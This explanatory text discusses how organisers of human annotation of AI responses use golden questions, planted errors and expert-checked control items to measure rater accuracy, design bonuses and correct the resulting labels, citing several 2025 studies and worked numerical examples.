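Organisers of crowd work have long mixed in questions with known answers, called golden questions, such as the hidden test questions in *Double or Nothing*. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied how to choose golden questions when annotators pick the better of two AI responses. They concluded that the questions should have nearly certain answers and look like the rest of the work.

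To find such questions, they used a reward model, an AI model trained to predict which response people will prefer, and selected the pairs on which it was most confident. On most of the six datasets they tested, the model agreed with the recorded preference more than 90% of the time among the 10% of pairs where it was most confident. They suggest that experts could then review the selected pairs.

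A test of the method used 90 annotators from Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Each annotator compared nine pairs of responses and chose the safer one in each pair. Two of the nine were golden questions, and annotators who got both right earned a bonus worth half of their base pay. For 45 annotators, the golden questions looked like the other seven. The remaining 45 saw the same two golden questions with an added instruction on which response to select.

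| | Accuracy on the other seven questions if both golden answers were right | If at least one was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Golden questions that looked normal | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Golden questions with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Both kinds of question helped to identify careful annotators. Those that looked normal separated the groups by 11 percentage points, and the other kind separated them by 7. That 4-point difference is less than a third of a question per annotator, and with 45 people in each condition it could easily be due to chance. Every annotator had golden questions and could earn the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the questions or the bonus made people work harder.

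Choosing questions with nearly certain answers may also lead to easy ones, which a rater can get right at a glance. Planted errors partly avoid this problem, because the organiser knows exactly what is wrong with the answer even if the error is subtle enough that most raters miss it.

### A pass mark or a payment for each error

The Prolific bonus depended on passing a test. Liu and colleagues show that people paid this way have an incentive to do just enough to pass. Suppose a rater gets a bonus for catching at least five of ten planted errors. A rater who catches 60% of errors passes 83% of the time, and one who catches 80% passes more than 99% of the time, so improving from 80% to 90% earns almost no extra money.

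Paying a separate bonus for each planted error caught rewards every improvement. A companion paper, *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), supports this choice when the organiser has many questions for judging each annotator. It compares pay that rises steadily with performance and pay that depends on a pass mark against an ideal in which the organiser can observe quality directly. Ignoring constant factors, going from 25 test questions to 100 cuts the shortfall from the ideal by three quarters when pay rises steadily, but by only about 58% when there is a pass mark.

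The same paper proposes checking annotators against their own answers when there is no true answer. For a partly subjective complaint, such as a misleading tone, an organiser could show a rater the same output again some weeks later. A rater who flags it once and approves it the next time was probably guessing.

### Answers known to be sound

A rater who flags everything will flag every planted error. Deductions discourage this, but measuring how often raters over-flag also requires control items, which are answers that experts have checked and found sound. Suppose each rater sees 50 of them. Someone who wrongly flags 10% of sound answers is almost certain to flag at least one, while someone who wrongly flags 2% has a 64% chance of doing so.

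Experts can't always establish that an answer is sound. Recchia and colleagues collected 319 medical items, but the annotators marked only 222 as reliable, meaning they had verified that the question and its options were unambiguous. An adjudicator should therefore still read the demonstration when a rater flags a control item, since the rater may have found an error the experts missed.

Control items are particularly important when the organiser plants errors, because planted errors give raters a reason to act on weaker suspicions. Suppose a rater suspects 60% of flawed answers and 2% of sound ones after searching them, and flags an answer only if the suspicion has at least a 30% chance of being correct. With a real error rate of 0.5% and no planted errors, only 13% of suspicions are correct, so the rater doesn't flag them. If the organiser plants errors in 10% of answers, 78% of all suspicions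 are correct, and the rater flags them. But among the answers the organiser hasn't altered, still only 13% of suspicions are correct.

For every 10,000 unaltered answers, this rater flags 30 real errors and 199 sound answers. Whether that is an improvement depends on the harm from a missed error. If each ruling costs $1 and adjudicators uphold 27 of the 30 correct flags, adjudicating all 229 flags alone costs about $8.50 per error found. The organiser should also check how accurately adjudicators rule on the unaltered answers, because they may become too willing to uphold flags when most of the flags they see concern planted errors.

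An organiser can use planted errors and control items to measure how often adjudicators uphold true flags and how often they uphold false ones. The organiser needs both rates to set the bonus and deduction, and can't get them from ordinary flags without having someone review the adjudicators' rulings.

### Removing planted errors from the data

Under the one-objection rule, a planted error left in the records can make a sound answer fail. Suppose each of five raters sees altered versions of 10% of the answers, chosen separately for each rater. If raters catch 60% of the planted errors and adjudicators uphold 90% of those flags, about 24% of answers will have at least one upheld flag for an error the AI never made. The organiser has to keep a record of every alteration and remove these flags before deciding the labels. If a rater finds a real error in an altered answer, the organiser should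 transfer that flag to the original.

Yin and colleagues leave the altered answers out of their estimates and give the others more weight. With errors planted in 10% of answers, each remaining answer counts about 1.11 times (1/0.9). This weighting works for estimating an average but not for deciding whether a particular answer is right. When one of five raters sees an altered version, only four have checked the original. To get five real checks per answer on average, the organiser has to pay for about 5.6 checks per answer.

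The organiser can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones the raters missed. For example, a single rater might check 10,000 unaltered answers, and adjudicators might uphold 27 of the rater's flags. If the rater caught 60% of the planted errors and adjudicators upheld 90% of the resulting flags, the 27 represent 54% of the errors present. The answers probably contain about 50 errors, 23 of which are still labelled as correct. The estimate will be too low if the planted errors were easier to find than the real ones.
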